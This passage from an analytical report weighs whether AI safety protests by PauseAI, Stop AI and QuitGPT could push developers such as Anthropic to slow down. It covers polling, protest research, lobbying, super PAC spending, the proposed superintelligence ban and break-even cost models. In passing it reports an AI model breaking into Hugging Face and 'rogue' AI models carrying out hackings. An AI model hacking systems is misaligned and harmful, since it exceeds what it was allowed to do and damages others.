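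But companies can also influence governments, and they have far more money to spend on it. The objection is only as strong as the evidence that protest leads governments to act.

### PauseAI's theory of influence

Matilda da Rui, deputy director of PauseAI UK, and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, make much the same argument about their own work. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, they argue that many politicians need another briefing less than they need a constituency, an organized group of voters who care about extreme risks from AI and will remember the issue at an election.

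Da Rui and Fournes's main example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, she agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think such politicians are afraid of being early and wrong, because a politician who acts alone takes all the blame. A visible movement would make the same position safer to take. Bricmont may have meant this, but she may also have been politely putting off a lobbyist.

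PauseAI thinks a treaty needs a public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical plan, and an organization ready to turn a crisis into action. It works on the mandate, the political will and the readiness for a crisis, and leaves most of the rest to experts and policy groups. It protests to show politicians how many people care and how committed they are. It also hopes to recruit members through protest and train them to lobby. As an alternative to a treaty, it suggests pressing the companies that dominate the supply of AI chips (Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the machine maker ASML) to pause, since the whole industry would have to pause if one of them did.

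The theory relies heavily on a crisis. PauseAI UK imagines a serious but survivable AI accident that brings a million people to a march in Westminster and pushes the prime minister into opening treaty negotiations. If there is a 50 percent chance that the movement keeps growing until then, a 10 percent chance of such an accident, and a 10 percent chance that the government responds as hoped, the chance of all three is 0.5 percent. These are guesses, and other countries would still have to agree to a treaty, but even a small chance could justify a budget of half a million dollars a year.

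Protests against genetically modified crops in Europe, like those over AI, were small at first, but a few alarming events then turned public opinion toward stricter regulation. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries agreed to restrict human cloning without a strong movement calling for it. They think AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain by continuing to develop it.

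### Press coverage

AI protests have received a lot of press for their size. MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal covered the London march of about 300 people in February 2026. PauseAI attributes this kind of coverage to the subject being new. If so, it may fade as marches become familiar. Coverage is already uneven. Only one news outlet attended the opening of Wynd Kaufmyn's trial, and PauseAI US's demonstration at the Capitol in April seems to have attracted little notice from outsiders.

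Press coverage is the easiest effect to attribute to a protest, because it would not exist without the protest. It is much harder to tell whether the coverage changed readers' minds, because in 2026 they also read about an AI model breaking into Hugging Face, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the chief executives' calls to slow down. Those stories reached many more people than any march did.

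### What voters want and how much they care

PauseAI says that most people already want AI to slow down, and polls broadly support this, although the results depend on the question asked. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75 percent of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. That figure could include people who are worried only about electricity bills and don't want AI to slow down.

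In 2025, Gallup asked a more useful question, which had people choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. The majority accepted slower progress for the sake of safety, but that doesn't mean they wanted a pause. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence comes closer to PauseAI's demand, but its wording leaves out what people might give up by waiting for scientists to agree that the technology is safe.

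PauseAI's theory depends on how much voters care about AI. A voter can want AI to slow down and still choose a candidate because of the price of groceries. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's November 2026 exit polls were most concerned about the economy. Data centers near their homes are the part of the AI debate that voters feel most directly. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building one in their community.

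### Whether protest can change votes

The best evidence that protest can change votes comes from *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), a study by economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues of the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on April 15, 2009. The study compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it stayed dry, because rain kept people home for reasons unrelated to their politics. Comparing places with large and small rallies would prove little, since conservative places would have had both bigger rallies and more Republican votes.

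Places that stayed dry on the day of the Tea Party rallies had bigger rallies and stronger local Tea Party groups afterward, and they gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Each additional protester brought the party roughly 7 to 14 more votes. Members of Congress from districts with larger protests also voted more conservatively. The study's main weakness is that neighboring places share the same weather, so it has fewer independent comparisons than counties.

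About 4,500 of the estimated 5,000 attendances at AI protests in 2026 were in the United States. If each were worth 7 to 14 votes, the total would be between 32,000 and 63,000 votes, or about 73 to 146 in the average House district, enough to decide only an extremely close race. This estimate is probably too high, because the Tea Party drew several hundred thousand people on one day and worked within a major party that could collect the votes. AI safety protesters have no such party, and PauseAI tries to stay nonpartisan.

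Irreplaceable's October walkout took place in about 50 American cities and campuses on one day, so researchers could use differences in weather to estimate its effect, as was done for the Tea Party protests. They would probably detect no effect, because the votes involved would be too few to separate from everything else that affects an election. Going by the Tea Party figures, if good weather brought an extra 50 people to a city's protest, the result would be at most 700 more votes.

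Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) suggests that tactics matter as well as numbers. He studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests. Nonviolent protests also shifted news coverage and speeches in Congress toward civil rights, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Violent protests shifted attention toward crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., to estimate that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election.

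The result for violence rests on better evidence than the result for nonviolence, because the weather provided a partial natural experiment. Neither result transfers easily to AI. Civil rights marchers faced dogs and fire hoses on national television, whereas the police who came to OpenAI's doors in February 2025 offered to let the protesters use the sidewalk.

#### Stop AI's effect on PauseAI

The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's more extreme wing on support for its moderate wing. It can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames them for what the radicals do.

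*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments in which 2,772 people read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights and climate movements. When the radical group used more extreme tactics, support for the moderate group rose, because the moderates seemed more moderate. Giving the radical group a more extreme goal did not have this effect.

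A study of real protests found a similar but smaller change. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a major motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have moved toward the moderate group. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else could explain part of the rise.

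*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme tactics such as blocking traffic or destroying property reduced support for the movements that used them. Disruption could therefore reduce support for Stop AI even as it increases support for PauseAI.

None of these studies concerned AI, and their findings may not apply to it because people have to be able to tell the moderates from the radicals, which is hard with names as similar as PauseAI and Stop AI. The studies of blocked roads are also little help in predicting the effects of an attempted firebombing. Da Rui and Fournes list several ways their movement could fail, and describe only an association with violence as potentially catastrophic. PauseAI refuses to ally with groups it expects to encourage violence, so any benefit it hoped to get from a radical wing would have to come from one it keeps at a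 distance.

### What lobbying has achieved

PauseAI has had its most concrete political success in Britain. In August 2025, two months after its protest outside Google DeepMind, PauseAI UK published a letter to Demis Hassabis, signed by 63 politicians, criticizing the company for failing to keep its safety commitments. TIME's report on the letter established that Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, the institute got early access to the next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

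One would expect this result if the campaign worked, and it matches Luders's theory, since early access requires little of Google. But this is only one case, and Google may have planned to provide access anyway. PauseAI UK more clearly deserves credit for the signatures, because it wrote the letter and recruited the signers. They show that lobbying works at getting signatures, but not that the protest outside DeepMind helped get them.

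Several of the signers spoke that December in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed. The group sent a memo to every member of Parliament and drafted some of the speeches. Such debates can't change the law. PauseAI UK has since campaigned for a law on liability for harm caused by AI, which it considers the most useful one Britain could realistically pass soon.

PauseAI US planned a four-day conference in Washington in April 2026 to train volunteers in lobbying and send them to the offices of their members of Congress. The group scheduled meetings for at least 60 people, mostly with staff. They asked the offices to support a global treaty halting frontier AI, to speak publicly about extinction risk, and to back the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal that had been stuck in a Senate committee for months.

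The meetings produced questions, contacts and promises to follow up, but no vote or new law is known to have come from them. Congressional staff are expected to be polite to constituents, so a friendly meeting is weak evidence of influence. However, one volunteer elsewhere in the network reported that weeks of persistent messages had won over his representative's office.

PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, thinks volunteer lobbying has achieved more than the protests, though fewer people notice it. If he is right, judging the group by turnout underestimates what it can do, and protests may be politically useful mainly for finding people who later write to their representatives.

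### Political money and the November elections

AI companies and their investors can pay for attention that volunteers have to work for. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections, accounted for most of the AI industry's election spending in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

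The totals raised come from two Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The spending figures come from Fortune (2026), run to late June and include smaller groups on each side. The last row concerns Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state AI safety law called the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress.

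| | For lighter regulation | For stronger safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raised by the main network | More than $140 million (April) | More than $80 million (June) |
| Spent on 2026 elections by late June | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| Spent on the Bores primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised 280 times what PauseAI and PauseAI US together spend in a year. But by June, the AI safety side had spent more on elections than its opponents.

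That money comes from donors whose aims differ from the protesters'. Anthropic gave $40 million, about five hours of its revenue, to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, in two payments (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says governments should be able to slow or block the release of a dangerous model, which falls well short of the pause PauseAI wants. It barred the nonprofit from using its gifts to influence elections. This restriction may limit campaign spending less than it appears to, because Anthropic's money can cover policy work and leave more of other donors' money for campaigns.

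Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the Public First network $1 million. Anthropic has also set up a political action committee funded by voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year per employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

#### What the money bought

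Bores came second in the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated its target without getting a friendlier candidate. Estimates of the spending for Bores vary, with Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reporting nearly $19 million from three groups. Bores told an interviewer that the race had shown AI to be "at the forefront" of politics, though having just lost, he had a motive to say so.

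After the primaries, the AI networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which also supported October's walkout, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

The biggest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". According to Stan, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

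One widely quoted result overstates how poorly AI money performed in the midterms. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the crypto industry supplied about $170 million of the $250 million, and $64 million of it went to one Senate race in Ohio. AI super PACs, including Public First, spent $79 million across 68 seats.

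The national swing toward Democrats also makes the result harder to interpret. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in close races lost, including those backed by the side that wants stronger safeguards. This suggests that their party's unpopularity hurt them at least as much as their donors' unpopularity did.

Candidates' advertising is better evidence that AI mattered. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which paid ads attacked big technology companies or their influence, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. It cites spending estimates of about $60 million. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so it has an interest in making the trend look important. But candidates usually test a message on voters before spending heavily on it, and this many are unlikely to have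 misjudged it.

Few of those ads were about superhuman AI. The most common themes were the cost of living, data centers and corruption, and some candidates warned of AI's dangers more generally. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also concludes that opposition to data centers helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. Local campaigners can claim some credit for that influence, but PauseAI and Stop AI can claim very little.

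The election may also have made AI more partisan. Newsweek scored members of Congress from one, for skeptics, to five, for boosters. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Rouhandeh. This split gives protesters more allies in one party, but it could make it harder to ratify a treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### The bills in Congress

The bill closest to the protesters' demands is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has written safety rules and begun reviewing models. Companies that broke the ban could face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

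The bill's broad definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If courts interpret the bill that way, developers could lose their current products as well as the next generation. That would cost them far more than the pauses estimated earlier, which gives them a strong reason to fight the bill.

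The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If it is still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill followed a summer of protests, but its sponsors gave a different reason for it. When they announced the plan on September 3, they cited recent hackings by "rogue" AI models, according to Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026). By the time they presented the legislation on September 23, Amodei had published his call for slower progress and his main rivals had mostly agreed. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act that same day. Protest may have made the sponsors more confident that voters would support them, but so much else happened in the same few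 weeks that the timing can't establish this.

State governments have passed milder laws, including New York's RAISE Act and laws elsewhere that require developers to be more open about risks. Anthropic supported several of these transparency laws, which suggests that it didn't expect them to be a heavy burden. Like companies, governments have so far met only the demands that are easy to meet.

A narrower federal ban may now have better prospects. Reason reports that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize banning recursive self-improvement. Accepting such a ban alone would badly hurt Anthropic, but a law would restrict its rivals too. Democrats will control both chambers but would need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. President Trump, whose economic program relies heavily on AI, could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

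Some of the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19 called for the same ban. Reason's article on the bill came out that day, so Casar can't have taken the idea from the protesters.

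## How far protest would have to grow to match the cost of slowing

Protest would have to cost a developer like Anthropic about 140 times as much as it does now before the company would save money by slowing down alone for three months. If its rivals slowed down too, protest would have to cost it only about 40 times as much. Both figures combine estimates that could be several times too high or too low, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

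### What a year of protest costs now

The table totals a year's disruption costs for a hypothetical developer of Anthropic's size that faces every kind of protest at once. No real company has faced them all at once. QuitGPT, for example, took customers from OpenAI, while Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of the US app chart, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

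| Route | Low | High | Measured inputs | Assumed inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Offices | $15,500 | $5 million | Anthropic's staff cost; length of the Washington occupation | Number of staff affected; share of work lost; four blockades a year at the high end |
| Executive security | $0.3 million | $2 million | $2.75 million spent guarding Amodei in 2025 | A tenth of the cost due to protest; a sevenfold rise at the high end |
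| Staff departures | $0 | $10 million | None | Up to five resignations at $2 million each |
| Customers | $5 million | $60 million | Subscription price | 200,000 to 500,000 cancellations; profit margin of 11 to 50 percent |
| Investors | $0 | $44 million | Anthropic's quarterly share pay | Shares up to 1 percent lower all year |
| Data centers | $0 | $220 million | Capacity affected in Texas and New York | Length and cost of delays; up to a tenth due to safety protesters |
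| **Total** | **$6 million** | **$341 million** | | |

The high figure for customers uses Alberto's invented case of 500,000 lost subscriptions, which would cost OpenAI about $10 million a month in revenue.

Some losses could be counted twice. A boycott can reduce both sales and the share price, so the row for investors includes only the extra shares a company would have to give its employees. New York's moratorium is both local opposition and government action, but it appears only under data centers. The 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models is excluded because protesters didn't cause it.

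The total is a generous estimate of the protesters' effect. Nearly two-thirds of the high figure comes from a guess about their share of the data center delays, and the total also includes QuitGPT, which never asked for a slowdown. Without those two rows, the total falls to between $0.3 million and $61 million.

### Break-even multiples

The middle column below shows the geometric mean of each concession cost divided by that of the disruption cost, which is about $44 million. The smallest multiple is the low concession cost divided by the high disruption cost, and the largest is the high concession cost divided by the low disruption cost.

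| Demand | Concession cost | Smallest multiple | Middle multiple | Largest multiple |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Embedded outside evaluators | $20 million to $0.7 billion | 0.06 | 3 | 130 |
| Public support for a conditional pause | $0.1 billion to $2 billion | 0.3 | 10 | 360 |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | $30 million to $13 billion | 0.09 | 14 | 2,300 |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | $0.2 billion to $9 billion | 0.6 | 31 | 1,600 |
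| Three-month coordinated slowdown | $0.3 billion to $10 billion | 0.9 | 40 | 1,800 |
| One-year coordinated stop | $0.8 billion to $20 billion | 2 | 92 | 3,600 |
| Three-month unilateral slowdown | $1 billion to $35 billion | 3 | 136 | 6,300 |
| One-year unilateral stop | $2.5 billion to $67 billion | 7 | 297 | 12,000 |

The main measured inputs to these concession costs are Anthropic's quarterly revenue and growth, first reported in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). The share of that growth that depends on new models and the profit each lost sale would have brought are guesses.

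A multiple below 1 would mean that protest already costs more than the concession. This is unlikely for any concession except outside evaluators, because every uncertain input would have to turn out in the protesters' favor. Excluding the protest costs from QuitGPT and the data centers raises the middle multiple for a three-month unilateral slowdown from 136 to about 1,400.

These multiples all assume that protest is certain to last and that conceding is certain to end it. If managers see an 80 percent chance that protest lasts and a 25 percent chance that conceding ends it, every multiple is five times as large.

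Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted embedded evaluators. By the middle estimate, protest would have to grow less to match the cost of this demand than that of any other. Anthropic also delayed pretraining by six weeks, which by the middle estimate cost it 14 times as much as a year of protest. The cost of protest therefore explains the delay poorly, and the company's stated aim of making its next model safer explains it better.

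### How growth changes the gap

Disruption cost could catch up with concession cost over time if it grew faster. Suppose disruption cost *D* grows at a continuous annual rate *d*, and concession cost *C* at a rate *c*. They are equal after *T* years if

*D*e^(*dT*) = *C*e^(*cT*)

which gives

*T* = ln(*C*/*D*) / (*d* − *c*).

If *D* starts below *C* and *d* is no greater than *c*, they never meet.

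A hypothetical developer loses $5 million a year to protest and would lose $20 billion by slowing down. If the disruption cost doubles every six months and the concession cost doubles every year, *d* is 1.39 and *c* is 0.69. The concession cost starts at 4,000 times the disruption cost, and the natural logarithm of 4,000 is 8.29, so the two are equal after 8.29 / (1.39 − 0.69), or about 12 years. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

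| Change to the invented case | Years until the costs meet |
|---|---:|
| None | 12 |
| *D* starts at $50 million | 8.6 |
| *C* starts at $2 billion | 8.6 |
| *D* doubles every four months | 6 |
| *D* doubles every nine months | 36 |
| *C* doubles every two years | 8 |
| *C* doubles every six months | Never |

The growth rates matter more than the starting amounts. A tenfold error in either cost changes the wait by a little over three years, but lengthening the doubling time of *D* from six months to nine triples it. These rates shouldn't be extended very far, because after 12 years both costs in the example would be about $80 trillion a year, roughly two-thirds of the world's current economic output.

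Recent turnout points to faster growth in protest than the summer marches did. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on November 21, more than three times the turnout of the London march in February. That implies a doubling time of about five months, shorter than PauseAI UK's seven months. Two weeks after the rally, a London march by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug drew hundreds.

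In *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), the group's director tells a critic that he never meant people to take the seven-month figure seriously as a specific number. He meant only to show that protests were growing and that the growth was accelerating.

If the cost of slowing rises in line with revenue, it has been growing about as fast as protest costs. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*), so it doubled about every 3.3 months on average over that year. By the third quarter, growth had slowed to a doubling every 5.4 months. If Anthropic kept up that slower pace and protest costs doubled every five months, a 136-fold gap would take more than 40 years to close.

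If Anthropic's revenue doubled only once a year, the same gap would close in about five years. The gap would also start smaller, because a slower-growing company gives up less by waiting. But a protest that doubled every five months for five years would draw more than 4 million people, and a march of that size still might not cost Anthropic much.

Unlike a blockade, a boycott costs a developer more as its revenue grows. If a fixed share of customers stays away, lost sales double when revenue doubles. The number of times larger a boycott would have to be to match the cost of slowing therefore stays about the same however large the developer becomes, while a blockade of the same size matters less each year.

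### Five kinds of escalation

The table below gives the estimated yearly cost of each kind of escalation to a developer of Anthropic's size. The last column lists the demands that would cost less to meet than the disruption would, based on the middle estimate for each.

| Escalation | Cost in a year | Middle | Demands it could pay for |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Marches and blockades, 10 times larger | $0.2 million to $50 million | $3 million | None |
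| Marches and blockades, 100 times larger | $2 million to $500 million | $28 million | None |
| A quarter of individual subscribers leave for a year | $0.4 billion to $1.7 billion | $0.8 billion | Evaluators, conditional pause, six-week delay |
| A quarter of all customers leave for a year | $1.9 billion to $8.5 billion | $4 billion | Those, plus the 14-day wait and a three-month coordinated slowdown; barely a one-year coordinated stop |
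| A tenth of research staff leave | $0.5 billion to $8.4 billion | $2.1 billion | Up to a three-month coordinated slowdown |
| A third of new data centers open a year late | $0.4 billion to $13 billion | $2.4 billion | Up to a three-month coordinated slowdown |
| A mass movement makes a one-year legal stop 30 percentage points likelier | $0.2 billion to $6 billion | $1.2 billion | Evaluators, conditional pause, six-week delay |

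#### Larger marches and blockades

A hundredfold increase would mean about 500,000 attendances a year. Tea Party protests drew several hundred thousand people in a single day, so protest on that scale has happened in the United States. The arrests also have a precedent in London, where police arrested more than 1,000 people during Extinction Rebellion's protests in April 2019.

Larger crowds would barely change a developer's costs unless they stopped people from working. The high estimate of $500 million assumes 400 blockades a year and employees who never get better at working from home. Protest at that level could cost a developer at least as much as outside evaluators and a conditional pause would, but not as much as a slowdown.

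#### A lasting mass boycott

Rutger Bregman, quoted by Alberto, cites the 1977 Nestlé and 2023 Bud Light boycotts as examples of what QuitGPT could achieve. Bud Light lost roughly a quarter of its American sales for months, so it is a reasonable precedent for a boycott of the size in the table. But neither boycott asked people to give up a whole kind of product. Bud Light drinkers could buy another beer, and Nestlé's critics wanted the company to change how it marketed baby formula.

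There may not be enough paying consumers for a boycott to work. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School working paper that used card data on 174 million consumers and found that about 2.9 percent of them paid for a major AI service in April 2026. If that holds for all 270 million or so American adults, about 8 million people pay. At $20 a month each, they spend about $1.9 billion a year on all the developers combined. If half of that is profit, losing all of them would cost the industry slightly less than the lowest estimate of what slowing down would cost Anthropic alone.

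The card data also suggest that the table's figure for individual subscribers is too high. The figure is based on the assumption that they provide a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, or about $14 billion a year. That is hard to reconcile with so few paying Americans, unless many subscribers pay far more than $20 a month or live abroad.

The four main providers keep only 20 to 45 percent of their subscribers for a year. This makes it easier to persuade people to leave, but developers already replace more than half of their subscribers every year. The researchers found that consumers increasingly see the services as close substitutes and are much more loyal to AI than to any one company, so a campaign can more easily persuade people to leave OpenAI than to give up AI.

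A committed minority might persuade everyone else. Alberto cites an experiment in which Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of 20 people settle on a convention, then planted members to push for a different one. The whole group switched when the planted minority reached 25 percent, but smaller minorities failed. A quarter of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is 225 million people, about 90 times the 2.5 million that QuitGPT claimed in March. Alberto notes that the experiment tested social conventions in small groups, and that the threshold for dropping a product may be lower.

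#### The departure of a tenth of research staff

If Anthropic has 1,500 researchers (a guess), 150 of them would have to leave. Replacing them at $2 million each would cost $300 million. The rest of the estimate assumes that their absence delays the next model by three weeks.

Smaller companies have lost a larger share of their staff over a matter of principle. About a third of the employees of the software company Basecamp took buyouts in 2021 after it restricted political discussion at work. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, but Microsoft had offered them jobs. The closest precedent within AI is discouraging for protesters, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and then started another frontier developer.

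Unlike other kinds of pressure, a walkout slows the company whether or not managers agree. Once it has delayed the next model by three weeks, promising to slow by three weeks costs the company little extra and might bring some of the researchers back.

#### Long delays to data centers

A third of new data centers would open a year late only if several of the states with the most construction adopted moratoria like New York's and kept them. The nuclear industry faced a similar pause after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when American regulators stopped licensing new reactors for about a year.

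The political effort against data centers is already large. Data Center Watch counted more than 300 state data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and politicians of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. But a developer would not win the approval of residents who oppose data centers by slowing its research.

#### A mass movement after an accident or job losses

PauseAI UK hopes to see a million people march in Westminster, about 1,000 times as many as attended November's rally. Miller's critic calculated that the seven-month trend would bring turnout to only about 10,000 by early 2029, so an accident would have to multiply it by 100 to reach a million.

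A march that large took place in London in February 2003, when about a million people protested against the coming invasion of Iraq. Britain joined the invasion the next month. Germany decided to close all its reactors within months of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, but it already had a strong antinuclear movement and had planned a phaseout before. France's yellow vests may be the nearest precedent for a movement driven by lost income. Fewer than 300,000 people turned out on the first day in November 2018, and the government dropped a planned fuel tax increase within three weeks.

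*Go Mobilize*, which studies protests against genetically modified crops, points out that European governments could restrict those crops without a treaty and without much fear of losing an arms race. It suggests that the closest equivalent for AI is a temporary American moratorium, which the United States could impose alone because of its control over computer hardware.

Miller's critic put the chance of the whole Westminster scenario at 0.5 percent. Miller thinks this is too low, because he puts the chance of a suitable accident at 30 percent instead of 10 and thinks a government would be fairly likely to respond to one. If "fairly likely" means 50 percent, the chance of the whole scenario rises to 7.5 percent.

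A developer that expected such a law might agree to something milder first. On the estimates above, a three-month coordinated slowdown costs 38 to 50 percent as much as a one-year coordinated stop. Agreeing to the slowdown would be worthwhile if it were sure to prevent the law and the probability of the law passing were higher than that percentage.

### Whether 3.5 percent of the population is enough

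Stop AI says in its proposal that it can stop AI development by getting 3.5 percent of Americans, or about 12 million people, to take part in peaceful protest. A protest that started with the 1,000 people at November's rally and doubled every five months would take between five and six years to reach that size.

The 3.5 percent figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, whose original data, collected with Maria Stephan, cover 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. According to Commons Library, all of them had "maximalist" aims, such as overthrowing a government or winning independence. No government in the data survived a campaign that drew 3.5 percent of the population at its peak.

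Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, warns against treating the 3.5 percent figure as a formula for success. It describes past movements, and organization, momentum and leadership probably matter about as much as numbers. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6 percent of the population took part. The New European's *The 3.5% rule needs protesting* (2023) also cites Hong Kong, where about 2 million of some 7 million people joined protests that failed. The figure isn't a minimum either, since most successful nonviolent movements never reached it.

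The data behind Chenoweth's 3.5 percent rule exclude reform movements in democracies. Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group that had relied on the rule, notes that Chenoweth left out movements like those for civil rights and women's suffrage because their success is harder to judge. *Social movements and the misuse of research* makes a similar objection to Extinction Rebellion's use of the rule. The American protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 are a better guide to what large turnout can achieve in a democracy. Polls suggest that at least 15 million people, more than 4 percent of the population, took part over several weeks, but the main federal policing bill did not pass the Senate.

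Companies are even less like the governments in Chenoweth's cases. A ruler can fall when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying, and a very large protest makes that more likely because many of them have relatives in the crowd. A developer depends on its staff, customers, investors and suppliers. Twelve million Americans could march without including many of those people, and most of the marchers would have no AI subscription to cancel. If the protest did bring down one developer, its customers could switch to another.

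Stop AI also cites Just Stop Oil, which it says ended new British oil and gas licenses with far less than 1 percent of the population. This example is more relevant because the demand concerned an industry in a democracy. But the Labour Party had its own reasons to promise an end to new licenses, and the promise left existing fields open. The equivalent for AI would be closer to banning the next generation of models than to shutting down the developers.

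### Sudden jumps and how companies adapt

The growth formula leaves out a sudden jump in participation, which PauseAI is relying on. Da Rui and Fournes borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler to describe a single event drawing in people far beyond a movement's usual supporters. Miller gives a reason to expect such a surge. He imagines that the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve, with most people near the middle. Growth would be slow while the evidence convinced only the few people who need the least, and much faster once it convinced those near the middle.

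In the invented case, a sudden, lasting hundredfold increase in disruption would cut the wait from 12 years to a little over five. There is some evidence that AI protest can grow suddenly. The QuitGPT Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers after the Pentagon deal, according to Axios, and the number of groups opposing data centers more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

These jumps have not lasted. Opponents blocked or delayed fewer data center projects in the next quarter, and Claude's surge of new users soon faded. A hundredfold increase lasting one month would add only about eight times a normal year's disruption. PauseAI therefore wants a permanent base that can recruit people when a surge comes. Miller estimates that the group has about a 20 percent chance of building a base of 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the economy if its funding stays the same,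 and about a 50 percent chance if it has ten staff.

Companies can also adapt to protest, for example by having staff work elsewhere or by cutting prices to win back subscribers. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reports that data center builders have started to fight local opposition and are winning some disputes. If adaptation meant that every tenfold increase in protest produced only a fivefold increase in cost, a break-even multiple of 136 would require about 1,100 times as much protest.

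Companies are least able to adapt when pressure is sudden or when money can't relieve it. A company can replace 150 researchers over a year but not in a week. Companies had months to get used to the marches of 2026, but they would have no such warning of a serious accident.

### How coordination lowers the multiple

In the estimates above, slowing together costs a third as much as slowing alone, not counting any loss of existing customers. In the hypothetical case, protest would match the cost of conceding about 1.6 years sooner if that cost were cut to a third.

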